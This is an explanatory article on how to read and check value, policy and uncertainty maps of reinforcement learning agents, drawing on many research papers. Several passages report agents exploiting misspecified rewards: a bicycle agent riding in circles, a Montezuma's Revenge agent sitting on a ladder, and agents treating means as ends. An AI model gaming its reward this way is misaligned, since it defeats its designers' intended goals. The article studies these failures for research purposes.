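One such method, QR-DQN, outputs a list of *quantiles*, numbers that divide the predicted returns into equally likely parts. For the coin flip, half the numbers should be close to 0 and half close to 10. Their average is the ordinary Q-value, and their standard deviation, here 5, could set the colour of a square. More recently, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Flows*, estimate the full distribution, partly to identify states where the return varies most.

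The spread includes randomness from the agent's own moves as well as from the game. The corridor itself has no randomness, but the coin-flipping agent's return from cell 4 has a standard deviation of about 3.6 because the agent may wander before reaching the prize.

*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) draws QR-DQN's predictions as a surface over the states of a one-dimensional system. Each state has its own curve showing how likely different returns are. The curve has several peaks at some states from which the system can go on to behave in quite different ways. A map of averages would reduce each of these curves to one number, which could be a return that hardly ever occurs.

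But a network can predict a spread that isn't there. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) tested 33 agents trained with three distributional methods on simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. To find states in which the two best actions appeared to carry different risks, Prasad measured the distance between their predicted distributions, quantile by quantile, and subtracted the difference between their averages. If one action gives a guaranteed 5 points and the other a coin flip between 0 and 10, the result is 5. If one action is 2 points better at every quantile, the result is 0, because both cautious and bold players would prefer it.

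To find the true distributions, Prasad restarted the game 2,000 times for each of the two actions and let the agent play on. The first attempt failed without an error message because copying the game also copied its random number generator. Every restart therefore played out the same way, which made all the predicted risk look false.

Even with that fixed, the restarts refuted between 40% and 95% of the predictions for the 2% of states with the largest predicted differences in risk, depending on the game and the method. For QR-DQN, Prasad checked 735 states at all levels of the ranking and could not confirm a real difference in any. Shuffling the predictions among the states barely changed the refutation rate in the top group, from 79% to 81%. Networks trained from other random seeds also reproduced very little of each large predicted difference, so each would give a different map.

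The agent had already lost the ball in a fifth of QR-DQN's top Breakout states. All 2,000 futures gave exactly the same return, but the network predicted a wide spread of returns.

Prasad then built a ten-step corridor with real risks. Each step offers a guaranteed 0.5 points or a gamble with the same average, and the agent can see the size of every gamble. The same test confirmed the predicted difference in 143 of 147 corridor states. QR-DQN can therefore learn risk when it is clearly visible and varies from state to state. The three games seem to contain few real differences in risk between the top two actions, so the top of the ranking is mostly errors.

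The predictions were sometimes useful in the games, too. When Prasad used QR-DQN's predictions to pick the action with the better worst-case returns in the top Breakout states, the chosen action was truly safer 81% of the time, compared with 44% when choosing by average return. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%. Nothing in the network's output showed whether its predictions would help in a given game.

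The study tests differences between actions, so it doesn't measure the error in a map of each state's total spread. The lost-ball states show, though, that such a map can be badly wrong. When the simulator allows restarts, colouring each square by the spread of real returns is safer. This needn't be expensive, as Prasad's 9.6 million replays cost less than $9 in computing.

### Disagreement among networks

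Researchers usually measure ignorance by training an *ensemble*, several networks that start from different random numbers and often see different samples of the data. Their predictions should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) stresses that this disagreement isn't meant to measure chance. If every network correctly predicts the coin flip's average of 5, they agree completely, even though the result of the next flip is unknown.

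An ensemble of distributional networks can measure both. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, set out the calculation. For chance, average the networks' predictions at each quantile, then take the variance across the quantiles. For ignorance, take the variance between the networks at each quantile, then average the results. In this example, two networks each predict two equally likely returns:

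| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Chance | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1 or 11 | 1 or 11 | 25 | 0 |
| State B | 1 or 1 | 11 or 11 | 0 | 25 |

A map of total variance would give both states the same colour. More training should bring the networks' estimates closer together in state B, but it won't reduce the spread in state A.

Networks can also agree and all be wrong. In the extreme case, networks that start out identical show no disagreement before they have learned anything. For this reason, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues add the squared distance between the ensemble's average prediction and its training target to their measure of disagreement. Visit counts are a simpler substitute and work well in small games, but they don't measure how far an estimate is from the truth. For example, ten visits may be enough to estimate a fixed reward but too few for a very noisy one.

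Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, mapped how much 128 networks disagreed across a chain of states. The networks' training data came from an agent that always took action a, so it contained no examples of action b. The networks estimated Q-values for policies that differed in how often they chose b. The map has the state on one axis and the policy on the other.

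Disagreement was highest early in the chain and low near the end. It was also low for policies that rarely choose b. The early states were no less familiar than the later ones, but they left the agent more chances to take the unknown action. An agent that chooses b with probability 0.1 at each step has a 65% chance of choosing it at least once in ten steps, but only a 10% chance in one step. A dark square on such a map may therefore mark a state the agent knows well, even though the gap in its knowledge is much further on. The IxDRL toolkit's familiarity measure would not detect such a distant gap, because it uses only disagreement about the next state.

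Zanger and colleagues also tested whether an agent can use disagreement to decide which tasks to refuse. Their agent had to reach a door of a given colour, but could reject some colours before starting. It had learned from recordings of a player that systematically failed at some doors. In the largest grids, agents that rejected colours at random averaged 3.39 points. Rejecting the colours on which the networks disagreed most raised this to 4.64 with three networks, 6.09 with 15 and 6.53 with 35. Even three networks helped, but a map drawn from three is likely to be much rougher than one drawn from 35.

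*Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maps uncertainty as an agent explores a maze. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, instead of an ensemble. Uncertainty was highest at first near unexplored bottlenecks and dead ends, and it fell there as the agent collected data. Sending the agent towards uncertain places gave a final score of 150.7, compared with 41.8 for random exploration. But the Gaussian process is separate from the network that controls the agent, so the map shows where data are missing, not how that network responds there.

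### Decided in unfamiliar places

Ordinary training does not make a policy undecided in states the agent has never visited. In Suau and colleagues' two-row game, for example, a decisiveness map could show preferences just as strong in the row the agent never uses as in the row it does. Drawing a disagreement map beside it can help, because the arrow may well be wrong in a square with a strong preference and high disagreement.

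Low disagreement is weaker evidence that the arrow is right. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five networks that predict what will happen next in a game. When the actions resembled those of a policy for the task, the correlation between the networks' disagreement and their actual errors was 0.678. When the actions were random, it was 0.027. These networks predict future states, so the figures may not carry over to critics. If they do, disagreement is least informative on squares the agent reaches only because a researcher put it there.

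## When does a map show what an agent prefers?

A bright, high-value square tempts a reader to conclude that the agent wants to be there. In the corridor, cell 4 has the highest value, so on that reading the always-right agent wants cell 4. The conclusion rests on five assumptions:

- The critic's number is close to the return the agent would really collect from the square.
- The agent's moves agree with the critic's numbers.
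- The number is high because of the square itself, not because of what comes after it.
- The agent's preferences fix the colours, so a different map would mean different preferences.
- When the agent passes something up, it prefers something else and doesn't merely lack the skill to get there.

In CoinRun, the critic was wrong about the end wall and the actor walked past it. But the conclusion can be wrong even if the critic is exactly right and the agent plays perfectly.

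### Means and ends

Cell 4 gives no reward. Its value of 10 comes entirely from the prize in the next cell, so it is useful only as a way to reach that prize, and the agent leaves it on the next step.

Suppose someone reads the map as a list of what the agent wants and trains a new agent with those numbers as its rewards. The new agent gets 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 points for entering cells 1 to 4, and nothing for entering cell 5. It would step back and forth between cells 3 and 4 for ever, which is worth about 95 points from cell 4, and never collect the prize.

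Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this mistake in systems that learn a person's goals from the person's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell the difference may reward the wrong thing. In their definition, a mistaken reward *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it is a mixture of the two:

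mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward and is hard to leave. From there it can reach an instrumental goal, where each step gives a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state. The agent aims to maximise its average reward per step, without discounting.

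The table uses a terminal reward of 20 and a 1-in-15 chance of leaving the common state on each attempt, as in their illustrations.

| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, relative to the common state | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Mixture with β = 0.15 | 0 | 1.7 | 19.8 |

On a value map, the instrumental goal would look almost as good as the terminal goal, although the agent loses a point for each step it spends there. An agent trained on the true reward makes round trips, which take 17 steps on average and earn 19 points, or 1.12 per step. An agent trained on the mixture of reward and value gets about 1.7 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and only 1.3 for round trips. It therefore stays, and its true reward averages −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, the agent switches from round trips to staying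 once value makes up about 13% of the mixture.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The theorem covers only this three-state example. They expect a similar problem wherever the agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can easily revisit low-reward states that have high value. They say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings.

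The corridor has both features, and so does the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In experiments that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018, an agent had to use a ladder to get a key. Its learned reward was also high in promising positions, so the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

These results concern agents trained on the wrong reward, but a reader who mistakes a value map for a map of preferences makes the same substitution and would predict the behaviour those agents showed. The reader can also make the opposite error, because a useful means can lower the value, as extra tools did in Crafter.

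### A blank map with the same behaviour

Designers often add small rewards to guide a slow learner, and these can backfire. In slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned points for riding towards the goal but lost none for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer picks any function Φ (phi), called a *potential*, that gives every state a number and gives the end of the game 0. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

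γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over a three-step game that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, discounting later ones as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The game ends at s₃, where the potential is 0, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the game never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero, so the result is the same.

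Every policy's return from s₀ therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best policy is still the best. Under any policy, the value of each state falls by that state's potential. Riding in a circle earns no extra reward overall, because the rider loses on the way out what it gained on the way in.

In the corridor, the designer could use the old values as the potential, with 0 at cell 5. Stepping right from cell 3 then adds 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 to the reward. Stepping right from cell 4 earns the prize of 10 plus 0.9 × 0 − 10, for a total of 0. Stepping left from cell 3 adds 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71.

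| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old value, used as the potential | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| New reward for stepping right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New reward for stepping left | −0.73 | −1.54 | −1.71 | −1.90 |
| New value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value map is now blank. The best policy is still to step right everywhere, because every step left costs points.

A designer can produce any other map in the same way. Potentials of −2.71, −0.9, 0.9 and 2.71 give values of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, which are the original values in reverse order. The brightest square is then the one furthest from the prize, but the agent still leaves it and walks towards the prize.

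A researcher who trained an agent knows its reward, and the reward and policy together determine a single correct value map. But agents with different value maps can have the same preferences, if a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another. For example, one designer might reward an agent for reaching the prize, while another might penalise every wrong step. The two agents could make the same choice in every state even though their value maps are entirely different.

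Even a complete record of training may not distinguish such agents. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives these extra rewards with one that doesn't, but whose initial Q-values include the potential. Both make the same updates throughout training, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying every reward by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the game. The guarantee covers the best policy, not what a particular training run will find. Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that shaping can make learning easier or harder, so agents trained on "equivalent" rewards may end up behaving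 differently.

### Differences that survive

Shaping lowers a state's value and the Q-values of all its actions by the same amount, so the advantages (each action's Q-value minus the state's value) don't change. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every policy.

For the always-right agent in cell 3, stepping left originally had an advantage of −1.71. Under the reward that blanks the map, stepping left gives an immediate reward of −1.71 and leads to a state with value 0, so its Q-value is −1.71. Cell 3 also has value 0, so the advantage is still −1.71.

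Shaping also preserves comparisons between two agents in the same state, if both agents' values use the same reward. In cell 1, the always-right agent's value is 4.54 higher than the coin-flipping agent's both before shaping and after it, when the values are 0 and −4.54. Shaping doesn't preserve differences between cells, which are what a reader normally looks at in a value map.

When a researcher draws an advantage map for a PPO agent by forcing moves to estimate Q-values, the reward for each move has to include any shaping used in training. If the researcher used the original corridor reward with the blank-map agent's critic, both moves from cell 3 would score 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the agent would seem indifferent between them.

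Doubling every reward doubles the advantages, so an advantage of −1.71 means little without the scale of the rewards. Advantages also show which move is better, but not why. Right beats left in cell 3 because of the prize two cells away, but avoiding a fine could produce the same number.

### Many rewards for one policy

Shaping is only one source of ambiguity. The corridor's four right-pointing arrows fit a prize of 10 points, a prize of 1,000 points, or no prize and a 1-point penalty for each step left. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of reward functions that fit a given optimal policy. The set includes every reward function that makes the same actions best in each state.

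An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more if its mistakes follow a known rule. Suppose its action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q/τ) and the researcher knows that the temperature τ is 1. If the agent steps right in cell 3 with probability 0.847 and left with probability 0.153, the Q gap between the two actions is log(0.847 / 0.153) = 1.71. The researcher can use this gap to tell a prize of 10 from one of 1,000, but still can't detect shaping. A PPO network's probabilities aren't guaranteed to follow such a rule, so a researcher can't safely convert them into advantages this way.

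Ambiguity needn't matter if every reward function that fits predicts the same behaviour in the situations of interest. For example, in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two opposite corners. The correct rule gives a reward of 1 when the agent covers the block. The network learned to output 1 whenever no block was visible. The two rules are equivalent in a game with one block, because the agent hides the block on arrival.

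They then added a second block. The network now output roughly 0 when the agent reached a goal, and slightly less than 0 elsewhere. These outputs were wrong, but agents trained on them scored almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. They also describe a game in which the two rewards would lead to different behaviour. If some object removed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object.

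One practical approach is to choose the simplest reward that fits. Jenner and Gleave drew heatmaps of the rewards for every move in 10-by-10 grids, then made them unreadable by adding shaping. They used a program to search for the potential that made the rewards as sparse or as smooth as possible, and recovered heatmaps close to the originals. The method worked less well on rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between pairs of behaviours, which stayed noisy or differed too much from the true reward.

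The result can depend on the measure of simplicity. One of their measures of sparsity is the average size of the rewards over all possible moves. In the corridor, this is 10 / 8 = 1.25 for the original reward but only 0.73 for the one that blanks the map, so this measure favours explaining the agent as avoiding fines rather than seeking a prize. Their other measure, the average of log(1 + size), favours the original, which scores 0.30 against 0.44. The choice of measure made little difference in their own grids.

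Simplicity helps even less when the agent's competence is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns a reward into actions. If the planner can be anything, every reward fits every policy. The always-right agent has at least three explanations:

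- It seeks the prize and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the prize and always picks the worst action for its purpose.
- It has no preferences and follows a fixed rule to step right.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring short descriptions doesn't single out the sensible explanation. The fixed rule is among the shortest, and the perverse planner takes about as long to describe as the competent one. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily show which explanation is right either.

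Researchers know more about how a trained agent came to act as it does than about how a person did. Training strengthens rewarded actions, so an agent that nearly always collects the prize in training is unlikely to be trying to avoid it and failing. That argument covers only the training levels, so researchers need separate evidence of what the agent can do in new levels, where goal misgeneralisation occurs.

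### Preference or lack of skill

An agent that walks past some cheese may prefer something else, or it may be unable to find the way to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the same difficulty with language models that navigate grids. The agents see the whole grid, so not knowing where the goal is can't explain a wrong turn, but limited ability is still hard to separate from a lack of goal-directedness.

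In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) developed a way to sort disagreements between two agents. Their agents drive in the centre lane of a simulated road and have to merge into the right lane, where another car is driving. A cautious agent slows down and merges behind the car, while an agent with a stronger reward for progress speeds up and merges in front of it.

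The program runs one agent and stops wherever the other would choose a different action. From there it lets each agent drive for up to ten steps. It puts the disagreement down to preference only if all of these hold:

- Both agents are confident. The program converts each agent's Q-values into probabilities, takes the highest for each agent, and requires the average of the two to exceed 0.8.
- Both give the starting state a similar value, within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
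- Each gives the state it ends up in a similar value to the other's, again within 0.1.

The idea is that two competent drivers with different tastes see the same potential in a situation and make equally good use of it. If one ends up much worse off by its own estimate, the program classes the difference as one of ability, not taste.

The study compared agents trained with different weights on progress to three others: a cautious agent with no weight on progress, a twin with the same reward and training time, and an agent trained for a tenth as long. Each entry gives all the disagreements, followed by those the program attributed to preference.

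| Weight on progress | Against the cautious agent | Against the twin | Against the undertrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 / 0 | 2,910 / 0 | 2,691 / 0 |
| 2 | 2,779 / 182 | 2,000 / 0 | 2,001 / 0 |
| 3 | 2,464 / 216 | 1,843 / 0 | 2,006 / 0 |
| 4 | 2,756 / 927 | 2,000 / 0 | 3,000 / 0 |

The agent with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, as the cautious agent did, so the correct value in its row is 0. The agents with higher weights merged in front. Comparing two policy maps by eye can be misleading, because the twins disagreed about 2,000 times or more without any difference in reward. Many of those disagreements may involve moves that hardly matter.

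The test was fairly easy because the undertrained agent had learned no meaningful strategy. An agent that drove slightly badly would be harder to distinguish from one with unusual preferences. The researchers set the thresholds by hand and acknowledge this as a limitation. The method also compares the two agents' state values, so applying potential-based shaping to one agent's reward could move a disagreement from one category to the other without changing how either agent drives.

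Another approach is to measure ability separately. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Everitt and colleagues that estimates an agent's capabilities in controlled tasks, works out the best it could do with them, and compares that with what it does. For a maze agent, a researcher could first build mazes where the only open route leads to the cheese. If the agent reliably reaches the cheese in these mazes, its failure to reach it in similar mazes with a second route is better evidence of preference.

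### Better evidence than a bright square

A difference between two moves in one state is better evidence of what an agent prefers than a difference in brightness between two squares, because shaping can't alter the difference between moves. But most squares provide no evidence about which goal an agent prefers. That evidence has to come from places where the choice of move affects whether the agent reaches the goal. In a corridor that leads to both the cheese and the corner, an agent heading for either makes the same move. Rajcic and Søgaard describe an extreme case, a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does can bring it closer to cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other.

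Decision squares are the most informative part of a policy map. Placing two goals at equal distances from one of these squares removes the effect of discounting, which would otherwise favour the nearer goal. The researcher still has to check that the agent can reach both goals and isn't just turning the same way at every fork.

Testing predictions on new levels gives still stronger evidence of a preference. The claim "this agent prefers the cheese when it is close" has implications for untried mazes, while "this square is bright" describes only one maze. A correct prediction rules out many ordinary explanations, such as a habit of moving up and right, but not Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse explanations, which fit any behaviour. New levels are most useful when they distinguish between the remaining explanations, as the goal-removing object would in the grid with two blocks.

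Skalse and colleagues prove that even accurate Q-values from one environment may place no useful limit on the rewards in another where moves have different effects. The result assumes that rewards can depend on where a move leads. In the corridor, for example, no move goes from cell 2 straight to cell 4, so the agent's behaviour can't show how it would value that jump, and the old maps wouldn't help us predict this in a new version of the game that allowed it.

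### Goals or habits

Suppose an agent passes all these tests. Researchers still disagree about whether it has goals or only habits that particular scenes trigger.

The argument that the agent has goals is that the same network finds its way to the cheese in mazes it has never seen. A fixed list of responses couldn't do this, because each maze requires different turns. Mini and colleagues also steered the agent by changing its cheese-tracking activations, which they describe as using the network's "internal motivational API" (an API is an interface through which one program controls another).

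On the habit view, the network contains several separate influences on the agent's moves. Visible cheese nearby strengthens one, open space towards the top right strengthens another, and the agent's move results from these influences together. The network doesn't need to represent an overall aim or compare possible outcomes. The maze agent's sensitivity to straight-line distance fits this view well.

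A trained network also doesn't receive its reward as an input. If a researcher stopped rewarding the agent for collecting cheese, it would keep collecting it, because its weights would stay the same. That looks like habit, but someone who thinks the agent has goals could reply that its goal was always the cheese, not the reward.

Some tests that might separate the two views aren't possible in these mazes. For example, an agent with a goal should find another way when its usual route is blocked, while one with a habit might stop at the obstacle. But the mazes have no loops, so there is only one route to the cheese.

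Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the question has an objective answer. They examine a definition on which an agent is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues a certain goal predicts its behaviour well. They argue that this measures how well a model fits the agent, so the result depends on how the researcher describes the goal. A mouse that goes to some cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Similarly, the maze agent's second goal could be described as "the corner", "the top-right region" or "up and to the right". These descriptions predict the same behaviour in most mazes, so a researcher has to build a maze in which the predictions differ before choosing between them.

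Their argument allows some descriptions to be better than others. A complete table of an agent's moves fits its past behaviour perfectly but can't predict a move in a maze that isn't in the table. An account based on goals can make that prediction, and so can one based on triggers. These two accounts conflict only where they predict different moves.

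## How can a map be checked?

A map can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so different claims need different tests. For example, playing real games can show whether the numbers on a value map are accurate, but not why the agent plays as it does.

### Comparing values with real returns

A value map gives a forecast for every square, and a researcher can test each forecast by letting the agent play:

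1. Put the agent on a square.
2. Let it play to the end of the game with its usual policy, and work out the discounted return.
3. Repeat this many times with different random numbers, and average the returns.
4. Compare the average with the critic's value for that square.
5. Do the same for other squares, including some that the agent seldom visits.

Researchers call this average a *Monte Carlo* estimate. The more the returns vary, the more games it takes to get a precise estimate. The coin-flipping agent's return from cell 4 of the corridor has a standard deviation of about 3.6, so an average over 100 games has a standard error of about 0.36. Reducing that to 0.1 takes about 1,300 games.

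*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) used 2,048 simulated runs for each of 256 combinations of state and action, more than 500,000 in total. Checking only the starting positions needs fewer runs. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) averaged 25 runs from starting positions and found that DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, noticeably overestimated its returns in most of the test environments. This kind of check is enough to reveal a general bias, but it doesn't test the rest of the map.

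In a small game with known rules, a researcher can calculate the state values without sampling by solving the Bellman equations, one for each state. The equations have to use the agent's own action probabilities. If they used an ideal player's probabilities, an accurate critic of a weak agent would seem to underestimate the values.

The pattern of the errors matters as much as their size. Here are the coin-flipping agent's true values with two imaginary critics, one that is 2 points too high everywhere and one that swaps cells 2 and 3:

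| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.75 | 3.36 | 4.72 | 7.12 | |
| Offset critic | 4.75 | 5.36 | 6.72 | 9.12 | 2.00 |
| Swapped critic | 2.75 | 4.72 | 3.36 | 7.12 | 0.68 |

The offset critic has a much larger average error than the swapped critic, but its map has the right slopes. The swapped critic's map shows the agent's prospects worsening from cell 2 to cell 3, when they actually improve.

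*A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026) points out that a value error shared by all actions in a state doesn't change which action looks best. In its tests on a simulated humanoid robot, another method overestimated values more often than the paper's own method but still earned higher returns.

A constant offset in the *state* values can still lead to bad moves, because the end of the game has a value of exactly 0. If a critic were 8 points too high in every corridor cell, stepping left from cell 4 would seem worth 0.9 × 12.72 = 11.4 points, more than the 10 points for taking the prize. An agent using that critic to choose its moves would turn back every time it reached cell 4.

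Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, give a formula that separates the two kinds of error. They apply it to the states within one run, but it works equally well for the squares of one map:

average squared error = (error in the average value)² + average squared error in the pattern

The pattern is what remains of each set of values after subtracting its average. The formula gives 4 = 4 + 0 for the offset critic and 0.92 = 0 + 0.92 for the swapped critic.

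Li and colleagues found that PPO critics often make the pattern of values too flat. One of their tests used Frozen Lake, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no discounting, so a square's true value is the agent's chance of reaching the goal from it. As they enlarged the lake, keeping the training settings the same, the critic's map became smoother and less accurate.

Part of their explanation is that every state in such a game has the same training target, the final result. Suppose the agent wins, and the critic's predictions along the way were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The average squared error is 0.31. Predicting 0.5 throughout would have given 0.25, so levelling out the predictions lowers the loss on a single game. Over many games, predicting the true chances of winning still gives the lowest average loss, but a critic that has not yet learned them can reduce its loss by levelling out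 its predictions.

The effect also appeared in language models trained on maths problems. The chance of a correct answer, estimated from at least 128 continuations at each point, often jumped between points while the critic's prediction hardly changed. Training the critic on just a few well-separated points per answer reduced its squared error at three points along the answer by between 11% and 36%. A value map of a large maze may therefore show little contrast because the critic's predictions are too flat, rather than because position hardly matters in the game.

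Checking a critic against its own training targets instead of real returns is unsafe. These targets often include the critic's earlier estimates, so the critic can match them without predicting returns well. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports a case in which the *explained variance*, a common measure of fit, quickly approached its maximum of 1 while policy training remained unstable. Explained variance also ignores constant offsets, so the offset critic would score a perfect 1 against the true values in the table. The swapped critic would score 0.67.

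### Predicting where the agent ends up

One way to test a policy map is to follow its arrows. Shalley Dash did this in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* for small grid agents that take their goal as an input. Each agent moves to whichever neighbouring square has the highest estimated value for the current goal. In the main experiment, Dash trained 20 agents from different random seeds on an open 8-by-8 grid, for 500 games each. With 64 possible goals per agent, that gives 1,280 maps.

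The agents reached their goals within the 16-step limit in 44% of cases on average, but individual agents ranged from 26% to 67%. Maps can show where the failures come from.

An agent that always takes its top-ranked move can go to only one next square from any given square. The grid is finite, so the agent must eventually reach the goal, get stuck on one square or enter a loop. All the squares from which it ends up in the same place form a *basin*, and every square belongs to exactly one basin.

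Dash uses *local goal support* to predict failure without tracing all these routes. This is the fraction of squares next to the goal from which the agent's next move would enter it. A goal in the middle of the grid has four neighbouring squares, so if the agent would enter from three of them, the support is 0.75.

If the support is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other square. Its last step would have to start on a neighbouring square, and it never moves from any of those squares to the goal. This proof holds for every such agent on a grid of this kind, however long the game lasts.

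Low support above zero doesn't rule out success, but it is a strong warning. Dash counted a goal as a failure if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of the possible starting squares, then tested rules that predict failure when support is at or below some threshold:

| Predict failure if support is at most | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.171 |
| 0.33 | 0.988 | 0.611 |
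| 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.929 |
| 0.75 | 0.800 | 0.994 |

Precision is the share of predicted failures that were real, and recall is the share of real failures that the rule caught. With a threshold of 0.5, the rule flagged 672 goals, of which about 619 failed, and missed about 47 other failures.

The rule correctly predicted the outcome for 92.2% of the goals, whereas always predicting failure would have been right for 52%. The rule's advantage was smaller on a 12-by-12 grid, where it was right for 87.8% of the goals and always predicting failure would have been right for about 78%.

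High support doesn't guarantee success, because it only describes the cells next to the goal. Suppose a corridor agent steps right from cells 1, 2 and 4 but left from cell 3. Cell 4 is the goal's only neighbour and the agent enters the goal from there, so support is 1, the maximum. But an agent that starts in cell 1, 2 or 3 ends up moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 for ever.

In the main experiment, all four neighbours of 34 goals led into the goal, yet the agent reached these goals from fewer than three-quarters of the starting squares. The largest rival basin for these goals covered about a third of the grid on average. Across all the experiments, which included walled grids and other training methods, a single rival basin dominated 54% of the 7,760 maps. In another 25%, the squares were split among several basins.

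These results apply to agents that always take their top-ranked move. The maze agent instead picks its moves at random according to their probabilities. If such an agent is next to its goal and has a 0.4 probability of entering it and a 0.6 probability of moving away, the arrow for its most likely move points away. The square therefore adds nothing to the support, even though the agent will enter the goal on about two visits out of five. For such agents, a researcher has to calculate the chance of reaching the goal from all the move probabilities or estimate it by running many games.

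### Testing an explanation by changing the game

Predicting where an agent goes doesn't show why it goes there. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims (87%) proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three of the 46 (7%) came with any further evidence.

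Some claims were untestable as worded. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating separately what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should result.

They then tested three explanations on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar. They used versions of the games that let them change the state and then draw a normal screen, instead of painting over pixels.

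The first explanation was the well-known one that a Breakout agent learns to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If the tunnel itself caused this, the bright area should have moved with it when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when they shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right, so the brightness depended heavily on location. This undermines the saliency map as evidence of aiming, but to find out whether the agent aims, researchers would have to record where it sends the ball.

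The second concerned the score displayed in Amidar, which was often as bright as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent was using the score to keep its place on a memorised route. The researchers altered the display in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They changed it to a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

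All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, so the score display does influence its play. But the score's brightness on the saliency map stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one result was statistically significant. The map correctly highlighted something the agent used, but it didn't show how the agent used it or how much it mattered.

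In the third test, the researchers checked whether enemies in Amidar become brighter on the map as they approach the player. They had seemed to, which suggested that the agent watches for nearby enemies, but measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this impression. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, all five correlations between distance and brightness were between −0.07 and 0.07.

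Some of this criticism doesn't apply to policy and value maps. A saliency map usually comes from blurred or masked images that the game could never produce, whereas the maze maps come from screens that the game draws. An arrow on a policy map also directly records the network's output, so it is clear what the arrow measures.

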